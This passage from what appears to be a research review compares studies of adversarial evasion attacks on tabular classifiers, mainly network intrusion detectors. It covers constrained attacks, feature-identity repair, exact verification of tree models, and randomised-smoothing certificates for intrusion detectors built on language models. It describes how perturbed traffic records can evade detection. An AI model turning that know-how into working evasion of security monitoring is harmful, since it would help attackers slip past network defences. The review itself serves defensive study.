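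The researchers also tried a defence that leaves the model's weights unchanged and replaces rows of the context with altered, correctly labelled ones. On loan data, this raised recall under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. They compare this with 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG. The same design fell to 12.1% on loan data in TabularBench, so the outcome of adversarial training evidently depends a lot on the details of the run.

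### Partial rules in two tests from 2026

Enforcing the rules often makes a model look weaker, because it turns useless attacks into working ones. Silva and colleagues built a robustness score that starts at 100 and falls as attacks change more of a model's predictions. Attacks count for less if the altered records are too far from the originals or have broken encodings. Their network intrusion detector scored 83 against black-box attacks designed for other kinds of data, and 73 when they counted only the most effective attack for each goal. With attacks suited to tabular data, the corresponding scores were 65 and 13.

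Most of the drop to 13 comes from A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data and used only in the second group. It changed 89.2% of the verdicts in 0.17 seconds. Without it, Silva and colleagues' formula gives a worst-case score of about 55 for the constrained attacks. Repairing the encodings therefore accounts for about 18 of the 60 points lost, and A2PM accounts for the rest. The test covered one detector with four features. It enforced data types and one-hot codes but no relations between features.

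Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) enforced even fewer rules in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. They tested TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two network traffic datasets, using a simplified version of PGD that could change every feature. The attack kept values within the observed range but did not round them, check relations between features or repair inputs that broke the rules. The researchers therefore describe their results as showing a vulnerability in the models, not as evidence that real traffic could evade them.

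The study also compares the attack with random noise of the same size. On the CIC-IDS2017 data, the attack on TabICL succeeded 35.1 percentage points more often than noise at the smallest limit, 0.05, but only 0.6 points more often at 0.50. The attack still changed many verdicts at the larger limit, but random noise changed almost as many. Few of the other studies include this control, so some of their high success rates at loose limits may also reflect sensitivity to noise.

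### Repairing flows in the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that repair sometimes makes little difference. The study used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 with 82 features per flow. The attacker could change 42 of them, such as the sizes and timing of outgoing packets, but not the server's replies or the TCP flags. Zaro tested a random forest, XGBoost, a convolutional network (1D-CNN) and a transformer, each set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless flows.

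After each change, the program clipped values to their range, rounded whole numbers and restored the order minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum. It did not at first enforce eight identities that define one feature through others, such as

bytes per second = total bytes / duration

Every clean test flow satisfied these identities. After attacks, including those at the smallest limit, 74% to 93% of flows broke an identity that involved a changed feature, averaged over the identities.

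Zaro then repeated the attacks and recomputed the identities after every step. The table gives the percentage of hostile flows detected. The limit ε applies to each feature on a standardised logarithmic scale, on which a typical feature can roughly double at 0.2 and grow fivefold at 0.5. The last two columns are for SimBA, an attack that moves one feature at a time up or down by the full limit and keeps the change if the detector's score falls.

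| Model | Strongest attack, ε ≤ 0.2 | Same, with repair | SimBA, ε = 0.5 | Same, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| XGBoost | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9 | 94.3 | 18.7 | 20.7 |
| Transformer | 94.6 | 93.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |

The largest change is 3.4 points, and the changes go in both directions. None of the changes in the SimBA columns is statistically significant, but the study used only five random splits. The 1D-CNN's detection under SimBA varied from 7.1% to 31.5% between them, so a real effect of several points could have gone unnoticed.

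The evidence for the tree models is stronger, because Zaro used Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method to look for any evasion within the limit, with rounding and order enforced. At ε = 0.2, the solver proved that at least 99.8% of the tested flows had no evasion against the random forest, and 100% had none against XGBoost. At ε = 0.5, it proved this for at least 98.8% and 99.3%, respectively. The proofs did not include the eight identities, but they still hold with them, because adding a rule can only remove possible attacks. Repair could not have made much difference to these models, since there were almost no successful attacks to remove.

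Zaro had planned to use altered flows in place of new kinds of attack, but found them a poor substitute. When the training data left out a whole family of attacks, such as port scans, the random forest detected 76.2% of that family on average, XGBoost 40.2%, the 1D-CNN 25.8% and the transformer 22.8%. When the robustness score counted only repaired flows, it still differed from the detection rate for unseen families by 24 to 70 points. On a second dataset, without this repair, the gaps were 16 to 68 points. A high score under rule-abiding attacks is therefore evidence of how well a model detects variants of known attacks, but not new ones.

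### Why repair matters in some studies and not in others

Other studies found large effects. Enforcing rules restored 34 points of accuracy in Sheatsley and colleagues' 2021 experiments, and CaFA's success rate depended heavily on the quality of the rules. In *FraudBench*, repair during the attack produced hundreds of times as many usable loans. Several differences between the studies can reconcile these results with Zaro's.

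The most important difference between the studies is probably what each compared. *FraudBench* discarded loans that broke the rules in one condition and repaired them in the other. Zaro counted flows that broke the rules as valid attacks before repair. If the study had discarded them, most attacks would have disappeared, and the neural networks would have looked far more robust than they were. So the rules can greatly change the score of an unrepaired attack but hardly affect what a repaired one can achieve.

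The type of rule matters too. Each of Zaro's identities defines one feature as a formula of others, so recomputing that feature immediately satisfies the identity. The eight identities remove at most eight of the attacker's 42 degrees of freedom, while the 360 botnet rules restrict the attacker much more. Zaro's unrepaired attacks already respected bounds, whole numbers and immutable features, so the experiment measured only the additional effect of the identities.

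The studies also differ in when they repaired the inputs. Zaro repaired each flow after every step, so the attack could adjust to the result. When Chernikova and Oprea recomputed features only at the end, almost no attacks still worked.

The effect also depends on how much the model relies on features the attacker can change. Zaro suggests, but has not tested, that the trees were robust because many of their decisions use server replies and flags. Nassiri and colleagues let their attack change all 75 features in another version of the same data, and at a limit of 0.30 it changed at least 38.5% of XGBoost's correct verdicts. However, their model had only 2,000 training records, compared with about 121,000 in Zaro's study, and their limit used a different scale, so the difference may not be due only to which features the attack could change. XGBoost also collapsed on the loan data under CAA,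 which confirms that trees are not robust in general.

### Certificates for the features an attacker controls

Exact solvers can't yet handle models with billions of parameters. Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee that works for any classifier. The program makes many copies of a record, adds random noise to each and returns the class that the model chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability p above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length up to

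R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius R is 0.25 · 1.28, or 0.32. The program has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, adds noise only to the features an attacker controls directly, such as the destination port and the number of packets sent. The resulting certificate covers any change to those features within the certified radius, but does not cover changes to other features. Li applies the method to two 8-billion-parameter language models fine-tuned to classify written descriptions of network flows.

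On the CIC-IDS-2018 data, an attacker controls 14 of the 25 features. When Li trained and tested LLaMA3-8B, one of the models, with noise on those 14 features alone, it was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.05 for 76% of the flows. Training and testing with noise on all 25 features gave 57%. The figure was 4% when the model was trained with noise on the controllable features alone but tested with noise on all of them, which is an unfair comparison.

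In another control, Li used the models trained with noise on all features to compare noise on the controllable features with noise on the same number of randomly chosen features. Across three datasets and two models, the average certified share was 70% for the controllable features and 72% for the random ones. The choice of features therefore determines what the certificate covers, but choosing the controllable ones doesn't reliably certify more records.

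The radius is also hard to interpret because small changes to several features add up to a larger ℓ2 distance. An attacker who can change each of 14 features by 0.05 can reach a distance of 0.05 · √14, or about 0.187. At that radius, the certified share on CIC-IDS-2018 was 69.4% for LLaMA3-8B and 55.0% for Qwen3-8B.

Such a certificate also covers changes that break the rules, which makes it cautious but not wrong. Features that depend on the controllable ones are a more serious problem. If an attacker sends more packets in the same time, the flow's packet rate rises. Li classes flow rates as only indirectly controllable and leaves them out, so a realistic change can fall outside the certificate even when the attacker changes the controllable features only slightly. An analyst could close this gap by adding noise to the controllable values and recomputing the dependent features in each noisy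 copy before the model classifies it. The guarantee holds for any classifier, including one that first recomputes these features.
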